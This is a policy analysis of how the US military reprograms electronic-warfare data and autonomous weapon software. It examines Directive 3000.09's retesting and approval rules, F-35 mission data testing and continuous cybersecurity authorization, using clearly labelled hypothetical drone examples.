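The wing tested itself in 2024 with its first internal exercise, which Aronson describes in the wing's own account, *Rapid Raven 24-1*. The staff simulated round-the-clock operations, starting with an emergency request for new mission data against a complex new emitter. The planners chose threats in several frequency bands so that most of the wing's systems would need changes at once. Participants recorded how long each task took and what slowed them down. The chief engineer concluded that better-protected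 communications and AI tools to support decisions could make the process faster still.

Koslov said afterwards that more than half of the systems had met the three-hour deadline, but he did not say which ones. Breaking Defense calculated that at least 35 had met it, and thought older aircraft with custom software had probably made the least progress.

This is a large improvement on quarterly updates, but the exercise left out some of the slowest work. It began with a request to change the data, so nobody had to wait for a sensor to pick up the signal or for commanders to notice that a change was needed. The three hours are counted from that request, so they aren't directly comparable with the weeks or months in the RAND study. The published accounts also don't show how many of the new files recognised the emitter correctly, or whether any began to mislabel something else.

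Koslov also said that how quickly the wing can update a system "will always depend on the system", and that the data have to travel from the front to Eglin and back over links that an enemy will attack. He thought that devices able to analyse a new signal and respond to it on board were still a few years away. In 2023 the wing also had more than 400 vacancies but room for only about 50 more people in its buildings.

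Vedula and colleagues argue that the Air Force eventually needs to respond within seconds or minutes, because software-controlled radars can generate signals that appear in no library. They recommend working towards machine learning that adapts in flight. If aircraft were reprogrammed on board in this way, nobody could test each change before the aircraft used it. Engineers could test only the software that makes the changes, and they would need to use signals it had never processed.

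### After Rapid Raven

Colonel Larry Fenner took over the wing in July 2024. In DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024), he said three hours was too slow, but he refused to set another target because people might relax once they reached it. By then the wing had taken part in Bamboo Eagle, an exercise in which the Air Force operates from scattered locations against a simulated Chinese threat. Fenner was considering moving some reprogramming staff out of the United States so that data would keep flowing if an enemy cut the long-distance links.

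Without a fixed deadline, nobody can claim success merely by meeting it. But outsiders also lose a simple measure of whether the wing is improving, and staff cannot plan their tests around a fixed amount of time.

In September 2025 Fenner said that the wing had in some cases halved the time needed for one part of the job, reprogramming waveforms (the signals that a jammer transmits), according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). The engineers build a waveform, estimate how badly it would disrupt the target and refine it. If the effect looks strong enough, they test it further in a simulation or on a range. Fenner said that they had limited laboratory space for this work.

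A jamming waveform is harder to test than a library entry because engineers need to know how the enemy's radar and its operators will react to it, and they seldom have either in the laboratory. To test a library entry, they need to know only whether the receiver labels a signal correctly.

Routine reprogramming is much slower. The 51st Fighter Wing reissued its 120-day standard in March 2026, two years after Rapid Raven. The standard is reasonable for a minor correction in peacetime, but it lets aircraft in the same wing carry different mission data for up to four months.

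### Accepting a risk to save time

A three-hour cycle leaves little room for tests that take hours. The wing's 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron has therefore been trying out a shorter procedure, Agile Integrated Reprogramming, which Aronson describes in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*. Its core is the Mission Data Risk Matrix. Engineers use the matrix to assess the risk in a new file and explain it to commanders, who can then decide whether the operation justifies the risk. A companion system sends the files over secure commercial links as well as government ones. The squadron evaluated the matrix and other parts of the procedure in exercises from Black Flag 22-1 to Red Flag 23-1.

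Aronson doesn't say how the matrix grades risk or which tests a commander can waive. Risk matrices usually combine the likelihood of a fault with the severity of its effects, and this one may do the same. The Air Force manual gives a better idea of which steps can be skipped or delayed. In an emergency, a centre can start work before intelligence specialists have confirmed the signal, send the file before checking it against the loading equipment, and skip the flight test. It must still meet the laboratory test requirement, but can do so by analysis alone.

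Grading the likelihood of a fault is hard when engineers have skipped the test that would have found it. They can rely only on experience, such as how often earlier files of the same kind turned out to be wrong. Without such a record, the grades will reflect little more than the engineers' confidence in their own work. A squadron that wants to use the matrix honestly therefore needs to run the full set of tests on its hurried files later and record the faults it missed.

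The value of the time saved also depends on how often the enemy changes its signals. Suppose, as in the expiry model above, that changes come at random and that each one makes the existing file useless until a new one arrives. If the enemy makes one change a week on average and the Air Force responds in three hours, aircraft have a usable file 98.2% of the time. An extra hour of testing lowers this to 97.6%. If the enemy makes one change a day on average, the extra hour lowers it from 88% to 85%.

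Suppose that a faulty file is as useless as an outdated one and stays in service until the enemy's next change, that the extra hour of testing catches every fault, and that repairs take no time. If the enemy changes its signals weekly, the test is worth the delay when more than about one file in 170 is faulty; with daily changes, the threshold rises to about one in 25. These rates of change are invented and real tests miss some faults, but a commander facing weekly changes gains very little by skipping the last hour of tests. A faulty file can also be worse than an outdated one, for instance if it labels an allied radar as hostile, which makes the test more valuable.

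### The F-35's mission data laboratory

The F-35 needs far more data than older aircraft to make full use of its sensors. It carries a mission data load, which is a set of files for one region of the world. The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin builds and tests these loads.

The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, found serious shortages at the laboratory in its report for the 2017 fiscal year. The laboratory needed several months to create and verify a load with its existing tools, and 12 to 15 months for the first load to match a new version of the aircraft's software. It also had too few signal generators, which imitate radars. A 2014 study had concluded that each of its two test lines needed 16 to 20 upgraded generator channels to represent known threats in realistic numbers. The laboratory ordered eight new generators for each line, which DOT&E judged would still be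 too few to imitate several modern missile systems together with their supporting radars.

A file that works against three radars can fail against thirty, because overlapping pulses give a receiver more chances to match a signal to the wrong entry. A laboratory with too few signal generators tends to miss such faults, even when its staff work carefully.

In September 2017, the manufacturer began delivering F-35s in the new configuration with an early load that engineers had only partly tested and had not verified. DOT&E described the risk of using these aircraft in combat as "undetermined". A risk matrix could not have helped a commander, because nobody had enough test results to estimate the risk.

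The laboratory had also practised an urgent update in 2016, which took twice as many hours as the Air Force standard for a mature system. It lacked hardware, and its analysis tools were not designed for operational use. Staff had no quick way to find ambiguities in the data, such as a signal that could match more than one entry. This contributed to the delay, and a quick check would also have made the files safer. Better tools can therefore reduce both delay and error, which makes them a more attractive way to save time than accepting a larger risk.

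By 2020 the F-35 programme aimed to release a new version of the aircraft's software every six months, but the matching mission data usually took longer. As a result, the final combination of aircraft software, mission data and supporting software received "minimal, if any, testing" before squadrons got it, DOT&E reported, and operational tests and use in the field revealed significant problems. The upgrades the laboratory needed to support later releases also lacked full funding.

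According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, a Navy press release of October 2024 said that the squadron running the laboratory had halved its production time for Marine Corps F-35s and "cut days off" the schedule. If the half it cut amounted to days, the remaining half did too, which was still far longer than the three-hour goal. Fenner was looking for software that could pick out unfamiliar signals automatically but had found none that convinced him. Faster data will also not fix the other half of the combination, the F-35's program releases, in which DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found signs of inadequate regression testing.

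### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Mission data suit rapid updates partly because engineers can read them. They can run every known signal through the old and new files and list each label that has changed. A target recogniser's file of internal values has no separate entry for a tank, so engineers cannot read it in the same way. Ricci and colleagues showed with their image classifiers that teaching a model new categories can spoil its decisions about old ones. An official could still describe retraining as a mere change of data, because the internal values are also stored apart from the program that runs them.

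Under the Air Force manual, a change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so it needs no modification proposal. Extending this exemption to retrained models would relax scrutiny of the updates whose side effects are hardest to predict. Less scrutiny is risky even for ordinary data. In 2024, a faulty data file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

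The effects of a new swarm behaviour might be hard to predict even if its code is easy to read. If engineers change a single number that sets how far apart the drones fly, the result depends on how each drone responds to its neighbours and how the enemy responds to the swarm.

Radar signals are also unusually easy for the Air Force's laboratories to reproduce. Once a sensor has recorded a signal, a generator can replay it to the real receiver repeatedly. A laboratory can likewise connect an image recogniser to its actual camera and computer, but it must then supply pictures of a vehicle from every angle and distance, in every kind of light and partly hidden. A few photographs of a new disguise will not provide that range, so a test on real hardware can still cover too few conditions.

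Even the Air Force's experience is discouraging for swarms. Koslov said in the AFA interview that the wing could probably model any encounter between one aircraft and one threat, but that encounters between many systems on both sides were difficult because jamming, decoys and the enemy radar's reaction to the decoys all affect one another. A swarm consists of many systems, so testers would face the harder problem from the start.

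If a mission data file fails to recognise a missile radar, the crew relying on it is in the most danger. Commanders regularly accept risks on behalf of such crews, and the crews have every reason to complain about bad data. Mission data also help an F-35 tell friend from foe, so an error could contribute to fratricide, but a pilot can still question what the display shows before firing.

A recogniser that selects its own targets has no pilot to do that, and its mistakes can kill civilians who had no part in the commander's decision. A matrix for such a weapon should therefore grade the danger to its users separately from the danger to everyone else. For a new swarm behaviour, the grades would depend on which rule had changed. A bad spacing rule would mostly lead to lost drones, whereas a bad rule for sharing out targets could send drones to the wrong place.

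Aircraft also usually come back, so the wing's engineers can study recordings from F-35s and other aircraft, and correct a hurried file when a crew reports that it failed. Attack drones don't come back, so developers who want to test them less would first need another way to learn about mistakes, such as having the drone send its last pictures and chosen target over a link that the enemy is trying to jam.

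## The US rule on retesting changed autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for appropriate testing after "any further changes to the system" once a weapon has finished its initial operational test. It has no exemption for new mission data, which the Air Force manual doesn't count as a modification of the aircraft. Lawyers must review modifications, and senior officials must approve some modified weapons again. According to a March 2023 Lawfare article, the directive sets out which weapons need extra scrutiny but bans none, though many people inside and outside the Pentagon think it bans some. The directive dates from January 2023, and the Pentagon was due to update it by September 2026.

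### Testing after a change

The Department of Defense gives this retesting the narrow purpose of ensuring that "critical safety features have not been degraded", but the directive's glossary doesn't define the term. An abort command surely counts. A recogniser's ability to tell an ambulance from a missile launcher probably should too, but a programme office could classify that as performance. A drone that hit its targets half as often after an update could satisfy this clause if its safety features still worked. It would fail only the directive's broader requirement that weapons function as anticipated against enemies who adapt.

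The tests must also identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state then needs tests tailored to it, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require operational testing of the whole system.

The phrase "as directed by the DOT&E" introduces both the general duty to retest and the specific duties about operating states. It could mean that the Pentagon's operational testing office decides how thorough a retest should be, or that it decides whether to have one. A separate paragraph requires the military services to test any changes made after the initial operational test and doesn't mention direction from anyone, which favours the reading that retests are mandatory and the office decides only how thorough they are. Either way, the amount of testing depends on this office, and the Pentagon has since cut its staff.

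The duty to retest a changed weapon begins only after its initial operational test, and troops may receive a prototype that has never had that test. The directive still requires rigorous testing of such a weapon, however the Pentagon bought it, but this clause gives the programme no starting point for deciding which tests to repeat after each update.

The US rule covers all corrections, whereas Ukraine's rule on type tests exempts some. Relabelling an update as a fix therefore doesn't exempt it from the US rule. But the Ukrainian rule specifies who drafts the test programme, who agrees to it and who signs the report. The US directive leaves most of that to the office in charge of operational testing and to the service that owns the weapon.

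### Operating states and the state transition matrix

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. The table shows a simple matrix for a hypothetical drone that selects its own targets.

| Current state | To searching | To tracking | To engaging | To aborted |
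|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Engaging | No | No | – | Yes |
| Aborted | No | No | No | – |

A searching drone can start tracking an object or abort, but it can't go straight to an attack. A drone that has aborted disarms itself and stays disarmed. Four states allow 12 transitions, and this drone can make six of them.

If an update let an aborted drone resume its search when it regained its radio link, one "No" in the bottom row would become "Yes". An operator who called off an attack could no longer rely on that drone not attacking anything else, because it could go from aborted to searching, then to tracking and engaging. Testers who checked only the new transition would see the drone correctly resume its search. They would find the danger only by following the drone through the later states, which is a good reason to test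 the whole system.

A matrix might also have exposed the problem with the Russian firmware that disabled the motor stop, because that change removed the transition from armed to stopped. An engineer comparing the old and new matrices would have seen the missing entry and could have asked when crews depended on that transition, including on the ground.

Adding a fifth state to this drone would add only one row to the table but eight possible transitions to check, four into the state and four out of it.

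Some dangerous changes don't alter the matrix. Suppose the drone moves from tracking to engaging when its recogniser is 90% confident, and an update lowers that threshold to 80%. The drone will attack more readily, but every "Yes" and "No" in the matrix stays the same. If the engineers had entered the condition or probability of each transition instead, the update would have changed an entry. The directive's definition seems to allow any of these versions of the matrix.

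It also doesn't settle how finely to divide the states. One programme might count tracking with and without a radio link as two states, and another might count them as one. A "vector" could even include speed, position and battery charge, which would produce far too many states to list. The programme that draws up the matrix therefore has some control over how often its own updates trigger whole-system testing. Having the independent testers agree the list of states before the first update would be a sensible safeguard.

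### The 2012 wording

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive was more specific about methods. It required "a regression test of the software" after any change that followed the initial operational test, using automated tools whenever feasible. The regression test had to identify changes in the state transition matrix and any new operating states. Every new or revised state then had to be tested, and DOT&E had discretion only over whole-system tests.

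The 2023 version of the directive doesn't mention regression testing. It calls for the "best-available DoD means and methods", gives modelling and simulation as examples of automated tools, and has testers look for new operating states and "other relevant changes". Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, welcomes this flexibility in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* because the technology moves so fast. He also points out that testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon rather than "ensure" that it works as intended, which he calls a softer requirement.

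The 2012 wording set a minimum and already allowed programmes to add new tests. There is a good case for flexibility, since rerunning old tests reveals little about a new jammer. But programme managers could now argue that a new simulation satisfies the rule even if nobody reruns the tests the weapon passed before the update. They might then miss the sort of fault that regression testing is good at finding.

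In other places the 2023 version is stricter. The services must monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. An under secretary must also oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help determine how safe a weapon has to be. The directive itself does not specify these thresholds. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new version did not radically change the 2012 policy and was an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons.

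### When a modified weapon needs new approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some defensive weapons that attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles, under an operator's supervision. All of these weapons, including the exempt ones, still need testing after a change.

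Approval of one version can cover later ones, but not a version whose algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon. Scharre calls this 2023 addition "particularly consequential". The directive doesn't define a substantial difference or give a way to measure one.

Whether the first approval covers a later update depends on how broad that approval is. If officials approve a drone for attacking one model of missile launcher, an update that adds a second model probably falls outside the approval, but the same update would probably be covered if they had approved the drone for attacking air defence equipment in general. Programme managers who expect frequent updates therefore have a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start, when officials have the least evidence about how later versions will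 behave.

Because the list includes expected countermeasures, a change by the enemy can help trigger a new review. Suppose officials approved a drone that they expected to face radio jamming, and the enemy then begins to use decoys that imitate the drone's targets. Even if engineers make only a small correction to help the drone reject the decoys, it now faces countermeasures that differ substantially from those the officials considered.

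But the clause refers to "modified versions", so the enemy's change probably doesn't trigger a new senior review if nobody changes the drone's software. The duty to monitor a weapon's surroundings might lead to more testing, but the approval would stand. A programme therefore has an incentive to leave an outdated weapon unchanged, because updating it can trigger another senior review.

If a modified weapon needs a repeat review, the officials must review it before formal development and again before fielding. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, which a two-week software patch is unlikely to have. The directive doesn't specify whether the officials would review such a patch twice, or once just before release.

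Outsiders can't tell what officials regard as a substantial difference, because there are hardly any public precedents. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon didn't become more open after the 2023 update. A programme office, however, can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created to advise on whether a weapon needs review.

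The rule also covers changes made at the front. Regional commanders must ensure that nobody modifies a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories without specific approval. If a unit's engineers rewrote their drones' firmware, as Ukrainian units do, and turned a semi-autonomous drone into one that chose its own targets, they would need approval from Washington.

### Legal review and the urgent-need waiver

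Legal review has a lower threshold. The 2023 directive requires the services to ensure that lawyers review the acquisition, procurement or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war, and it doesn't limit this duty to substantial modifications. The 2012 directive's requirement for legal review didn't mention modifications. Read literally, the 2023 text would require lawyers to review every software release, although a service could follow the Air Force manual and decide that new data isn't a modification.

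Lawyers also need the results of the retest, because whether a recogniser can distinguish soldiers from civilians is partly a factual question. If they compared only the written descriptions of the two versions, they would miss an increase in mistakes. The legal review of such an update therefore can't sensibly finish before the testing does.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Scharre describes as, in effect, an escape clause from the approval process. Under the 2012 directive, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, together with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could request a waiver. The 2023 text replaces "and" with "or", so in theory any one of four officials can now request one.

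The older waiver clause expressly preserved the legal review, but the newer one doesn't. A waiver probably doesn't remove the services' duty to review modifications, because that duty appears in a different part of the directive from the requirements that the deputy secretary can waive. It may, however, remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the legal review is complete.

The waiver also does not cover the retesting rules, so an urgent update still formally requires testing. But because the directive requires only "appropriate" tests, officials could shorten them considerably without requesting a waiver.

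Congress has since added a reporting requirement in the defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and give the weapon covered, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. A weapon updated as often as the Russian TLRS firmware could change again before the committees heard about the waiver.

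### Correcting a fault quickly

The directive also requires tests of any weapon that uses AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its autonomy algorithms on new input data. This is in addition to the proof of fast reprogramming that senior officials need before fielding.

Each correction is a change, so it needs testing too. Suppose a recogniser starts mistaking buses for missile launchers. Engineers retrain it in two days, and testers need another 12 to check the new version. Troops receive the correction after 14 days, and halving the retraining time would save only one day. A programme could pass a demonstration of rapid reprogramming and still correct faults slowly. The demonstration would better show how quickly a programme corrects faults if it ended when a tested correction reached the weapon, but the directive doesn't specify when it should end.

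The commander may have a third option besides using the faulty version or an untested replacement. The directive adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Until the tests finish, the commander could restrict the drone to a mode in which an operator selects each target, but only if engineers built and tested that mode in advance. The unit would lose some capability for 12 days, but the buses would be safer.

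### Three invented updates

In this hypothetical example, senior officials have approved the drone in the earlier table to find and attack missile launchers and their radars in open country. The next table gives the most plausible classification of three updates under the 2023 directive.

| Update | Retest | Operating states | New senior approval | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entry in the threat table | Yes | Unchanged | Probably not | Unclear |
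| Retrained target recogniser | Yes | Tracking arguably revised | Unclear | Yes |
| New mode for coordinating several drones | Yes | New state and transitions | Probably | Yes |

The new threat-table entry describes a signal that a familiar enemy radar has started to send. The drone's targets and program stay the same. The directive doesn't distinguish data from code, but it requires senior officials to check that somebody will monitor "data inputs" for changes that could cause failures, so the safer reading is that the table is part of the system. The answer on approval would change if the entry covered a type of radar that civilian airports also use, because even one added line of data would then widen the range of things the drone might attack.

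Retraining the recogniser is harder to classify, but the new learned values should count as a change to the algorithm. The directive refers to reprogramming "autonomy algorithms" on new input data, which is a fair description of retraining. This wording counts against the argument a programme office might make that retraining changes only data.

It is less clear whether the change is substantial. An update can reduce errors overall while adding new ones, as Ricci and colleagues found with image classifiers. One official could call that a modest improvement and another a substantial difference, and both readings would fit the directive. The kind of error ought to matter more than the total number. A new senior review would add little if the new mistakes involve confusing one launcher with another, but the officials should probably review the drone again if it now mistakes some buses for launchers.

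The yes-or-no matrix doesn't change either, because the drone can still move only from tracking to engaging, but what it does while tracking has changed. Classifying tracking as a "revised" operating state would trigger the requirement for tailored tests, which testers should run on pictures of buses and ambulances as well as launchers.

The coordination mode makes the largest change. Several drones share what they see and divide the targets among themselves, so each drone gains a coordinating state. Each may also be able to go directly from searching to engaging, since another drone can now do the tracking. This clearly changes the matrix, and DOT&E could require operational testing of the whole system.

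The directive doesn't specify whether "the system" is one drone or the group. A single drone's matrix lists five states, but three such drones have 125 possible combinations. A fault might appear only in some of them, such as when two drones are engaging and the third has aborted. The directive requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which supports testing the group together, but it doesn't specify how many drones to fly.

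The same mode might not need senior review on a semi-autonomous drone, though the update would still need retesting and legal review. The directive lets the operator of such a weapon select a "specific target group" and gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. If the operator picks the formation and the drones decide among themselves which one attacks which tank, the weapon could remain semi-autonomous. An error in how the drones divide the targets could still send one of them after something outside the formation.

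### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. CSIS notes that the yearly reviews after that put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, which covered the order, dated the last update to January 2023. Public reporting from that summer doesn't establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 wording.

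Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month about the risks that a rapid rewrite of the policy posed to American and allied forces. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials as hurrying to meet the deadline.

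The memorandum could make the retesting rules looser or stricter. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and someone could count a whole-system retest as one. It also requires them to test AI systems for reliability and to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a supplier from quietly updating a recogniser between tests if officials treated retraining as a material modification, a term the memorandum doesn't define.

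The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The methods must cover checks that high-security AI systems conform to requirements, as well as the systems' "sustainment", which means keeping them working after they enter service. The methods would therefore be a natural place to specify which tests to repeat after an update.

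## Continuous authorization of US military software

Directive 3000.09 covers how an autonomous weapon behaves. Before the US military runs the weapon's software in service, an official must also accept the cybersecurity risk of running it, an approval called an authorization to operate. This can take months, which is too long for software that changes every few weeks. To avoid the delay, the Pentagon approves the process that produces the releases instead of each release. That makes sense for cybersecurity, but it provides little evidence about when a weapon will fire.

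### What an authorization certifies

The official works from a file that describes the system, its protections (such as passwords, encryption and activity logs), the weaknesses that assessors found and the plan for fixing them. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk of a break-in, data theft or tampering, but doesn't certify that a weapon can tell military targets from civilian objects.

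In September 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, the procedure behind these approvals. The department blamed "static checklists and manual processes" for slowing the delivery of secure systems, and criticised assessments that captured only one moment. The trade publication MeriTalk reported in 2024 that many defence agencies had identified authorization as the longest step in developing and deploying software. If a team finished a release every two weeks and each release needed a three-month review, six newer versions would be waiting by the time an official approved the first.

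### Approving the pipeline

The *cATO Playbook*, a guide by the consultancy Rise8, traces continuous authorization to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that could produce a complete, up-to-date authorization file for every release. Kessel Run's first continuously authorized applications ran on servers on a classified network, where engineers could watch them and replace them within hours.

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo from its senior information security officer, made the idea general policy. To qualify, a team must monitor its system's security controls continuously, respond to attacks in or near real time, and build its software with an approved set of tools and procedures. A continuous authorization has no expiry date. The system keeps its ordinary authorization, and only the requirements for renewing it change. Officials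 can revoke the continuous authorization if monitoring reveals poor security, careless practice leads to an incident, or they become less willing to accept risk.

Under the Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, assessors judge the pipeline and the team's procedures and people. An applicant needs an existing authorization with no serious open findings. Outside specialists must try to break into the system within 90 days and then every year. A release has to pass checks called control gates before it moves to the next stage, and the team must also demonstrate these gates or supply screenshots of their output.

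When a software factory supplies a weapon, the factory and the weapon each have their own authorization. The criteria give the example of the Forge, a factory whose software runs on Navy ships. The two sides need an agreement for sending software to the weapon and results back to the factory. A ship can return results more easily than a small drone, which sends nothing while it sits in a crate and may send nothing when jammed.

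### One change from commit to fielding

Suppose an automated scanner finds a known security flaw in a library that a drone uses to shrink camera images before its target recogniser examines them. An engineer swaps in the corrected library and commits the change to the team's shared code. The pipeline then builds the program and starts checking it. The table gives the main checks in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.96, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024).

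| Stage | Security checks | Other checks | Next step after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop and build | Scan of source code, list of components | Tests of small pieces of code, regression tests | Test environment |
| Test and release | Scans of the running program, search for vulnerabilities | Tests of whole functions and links to other systems, regression tests, operational assessment | Pre-production environment |
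| Deliver | Search for vulnerabilities | Load tests, user trials, regression tests, operational assessment | Production environment |
| Deploy | Search for vulnerabilities | Operational testing, interoperability certification | Users |

The source-code scan finds nothing wrong with this release, and the flawed library is no longer on the list of components. The pipeline puts the results into an evidence package, along with a record of where the code came from and how it was built. Some gates open automatically and others need a person's approval. Under the manual, the head of the development team decides when to release the software to testing and production, and the programme manager decides when users get it. Security staff then watch the system on dashboards, and a problem outside the agreed limits can lead to a review of the continuous authorization.

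But the corrected library also shrinks the pictures in a slightly different way. The drone moves from tracking to engaging when its recogniser reports a missile launcher in five frames in a row. The recogniser misidentified a distant bus as a launcher in 30% of frames with the old library, and does so in 40% with the new one. If the frames were independent, the chance of five mistakes in a row would rise from 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, to 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, making the drone about four times as likely to attack the bus during a five-frame look. This unintended increase would probably be smaller in practice, because successive frames resemble each other.

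These figures are invented. The release would pass every security gate with better results than the previous version, and it would also pass a test on clear pictures of launchers. Security staff had asked for the change, so holding it back would have left a known flaw in the drone.

Regression tests might miss the problem too. Their purpose, according to the manual, is to protect "previously completed capabilities", and a team listing a drone's capabilities may not think to include not attacking buses. The pipeline would catch the change only if someone had written a test that included distant buses and set a limit on wrongful attacks.

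Approving a pipeline works for cybersecurity because much of a system's security depends on who can alter the code, where its components come from and how quickly the team reacts to a break-in, and these stay much the same from one release to the next. The conditions under which a weapon fires depend on the contents of each release, so a well-protected pipeline can still deliver a bad firing rule.

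How systems interact is even further outside the scope of a continuous authorization. The 2022 memo says that military systems rarely work alone and calls for monitoring the connections between them, which to cybersecurity staff means data links. A friendly drone and a friendly air defence gun may share no data link, yet the gun could start firing at the drone after an update changes how the drone flies. The security dashboards for both systems would show nothing unusual.

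### What the cybersecurity approval doesn't replace

Under Manual 5000.96, the cybersecurity process can support a continuous authorization, but it "does not replace the procedures identified in this issuance". Operational testers must run their own independent tests when the pipeline's data are not enough to judge how well a system works under realistic conditions, with trained users and an enemy trying to interfere. A programme's test strategy must also include testing each software release in a realistic environment, and testers must confirm that any rollback procedure works.

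In the example, the evidence package contains no data on distant buses, so it is insufficient and the testers should step in. But someone has to notice the gap first, which is hard in a package with thousands of passed tests. An independent tester is more likely to notice it than the people who wrote those tests. However, the manual asks testers to join the development team's work only "as resources allow". If a team makes 26 releases a year and the testers have time for four, they are unlikely to choose a library patch.

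The manual may also not cover some of the software that matters most on a small drone. It applies to software embedded in military systems, but its definition of embedded software excludes "firmware or software dedicated to controlling devices". The program that runs a drone's motors arguably fits that description, and Russian developers changed this kind of program when they disabled the motor stop. The manual could still cover a drone as a whole if software accounts for most of the drone's functions, cost or development risk.

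### The 2026 instruction on test evidence

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026) took effect on 8 September 2026. It tells operational testers to integrate their evaluations with the pipeline, plan early and observe development. It also tells them to accept validated results from automated tests, security scans, performance data and operational telemetry (data that a system sends back while in use) as evidence "of sufficient operational fidelity".

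This wording could mean that testers must accept such evidence when it is realistic enough, or that they must treat it as realistic enough once somebody has validated it. The first reading is more plausible, because the same instruction requires operational testing to follow Manual 5000.96, under which testers can still find the data insufficient. But the instruction's glossary doesn't define "validated", so a programme manager in a hurry could argue for the second reading and question the need for more test flights.

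Accepting pipeline data has advantages. A few days of trials give testers a small sample, whereas an automated test can run every night. Telemetry from the field also shows how the system performs against a real enemy.

Telemetry comes from a version already in service, so a thousand good flights with the old library are useful evidence about the new release only if the new library does not change the drone's behaviour, which is what the testers are trying to find out. They could also collect telemetry from the new version, but troops would then be using it before the evidence arrived.

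Another part of the instruction comes closer to testing behaviour. It requires the organisation responsible for each capability that uses AI to set measurable performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. How much this helps depends on what the organisation chooses to measure. Average accuracy can hide mistakes that the previous version did not make, so a separate limit on each kind of dangerous mistake, such as attacking a bus, would be much more useful.

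The Pentagon also wants organisations to use each other's evidence. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook calls sharing and reusing test results necessary for a programme's success, and the 2026 instruction tells authorizing officials to accept standard security evidence from elsewhere to avoid repeating assessments. Reusing a scan of a software library is reasonable because the library's known flaws are the same in any drone. But a result showing that the library leaves one drone's targeting unchanged provides little evidence about another drone with a different camera and recogniser.

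### Testing behaviour in simulation

A pipeline can test behaviour as well as security. An automated step could run each release through thousands of simulated encounters and block it if the drone attacked buses more often than before. Suppose each encounter gives the drone one five-frame look at a bus. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change from 0.24% to 1.0%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need roughly 1,600 encounters with each version. At a minute per encounter, 100 computers would finish in about half an hour, whereas no programme could fly that many real tests for every release.

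This is a strong argument for putting such tests in the pipeline, but their results can only be as good as the simulation, which has to run the part of the software that changed. Many simulators save computing time by giving the drone's software an object's identity, such as bus or launcher, instead of a picture to recognise. The recogniser and the picture-shrinking library would then never run, so the two versions would behave identically. A useful test here has to generate realistic camera pictures and feed them to the actual release, preferably on the same type of computer that the drone carries.

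The simulation also needs objects that the drone should leave alone, in the numbers and conditions it will encounter. To test interaction behaviour, it needs a jammer that reacts to the drone, realistic decoys, and the current software of friendly systems nearby. Engineers can get the friendly software from their colleagues, but information about the enemy's equipment takes longer to gather, usually a month for a new radar or jammer by the RAND study's estimates. If the simulated jammer is a month out of date, running another 1,600 encounters will make the results more precise but won't show how the drone performs against the current jammer.

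Someone must also compare the simulation's predictions with real events. Manual 5000.96 requires verification, validation and accreditation (an official's acceptance of a model for a particular use) for any simulation critical to an operational test. The 2026 instruction makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for establishing methods to validate models against operational data, including safety-critical behaviour "where applicable".

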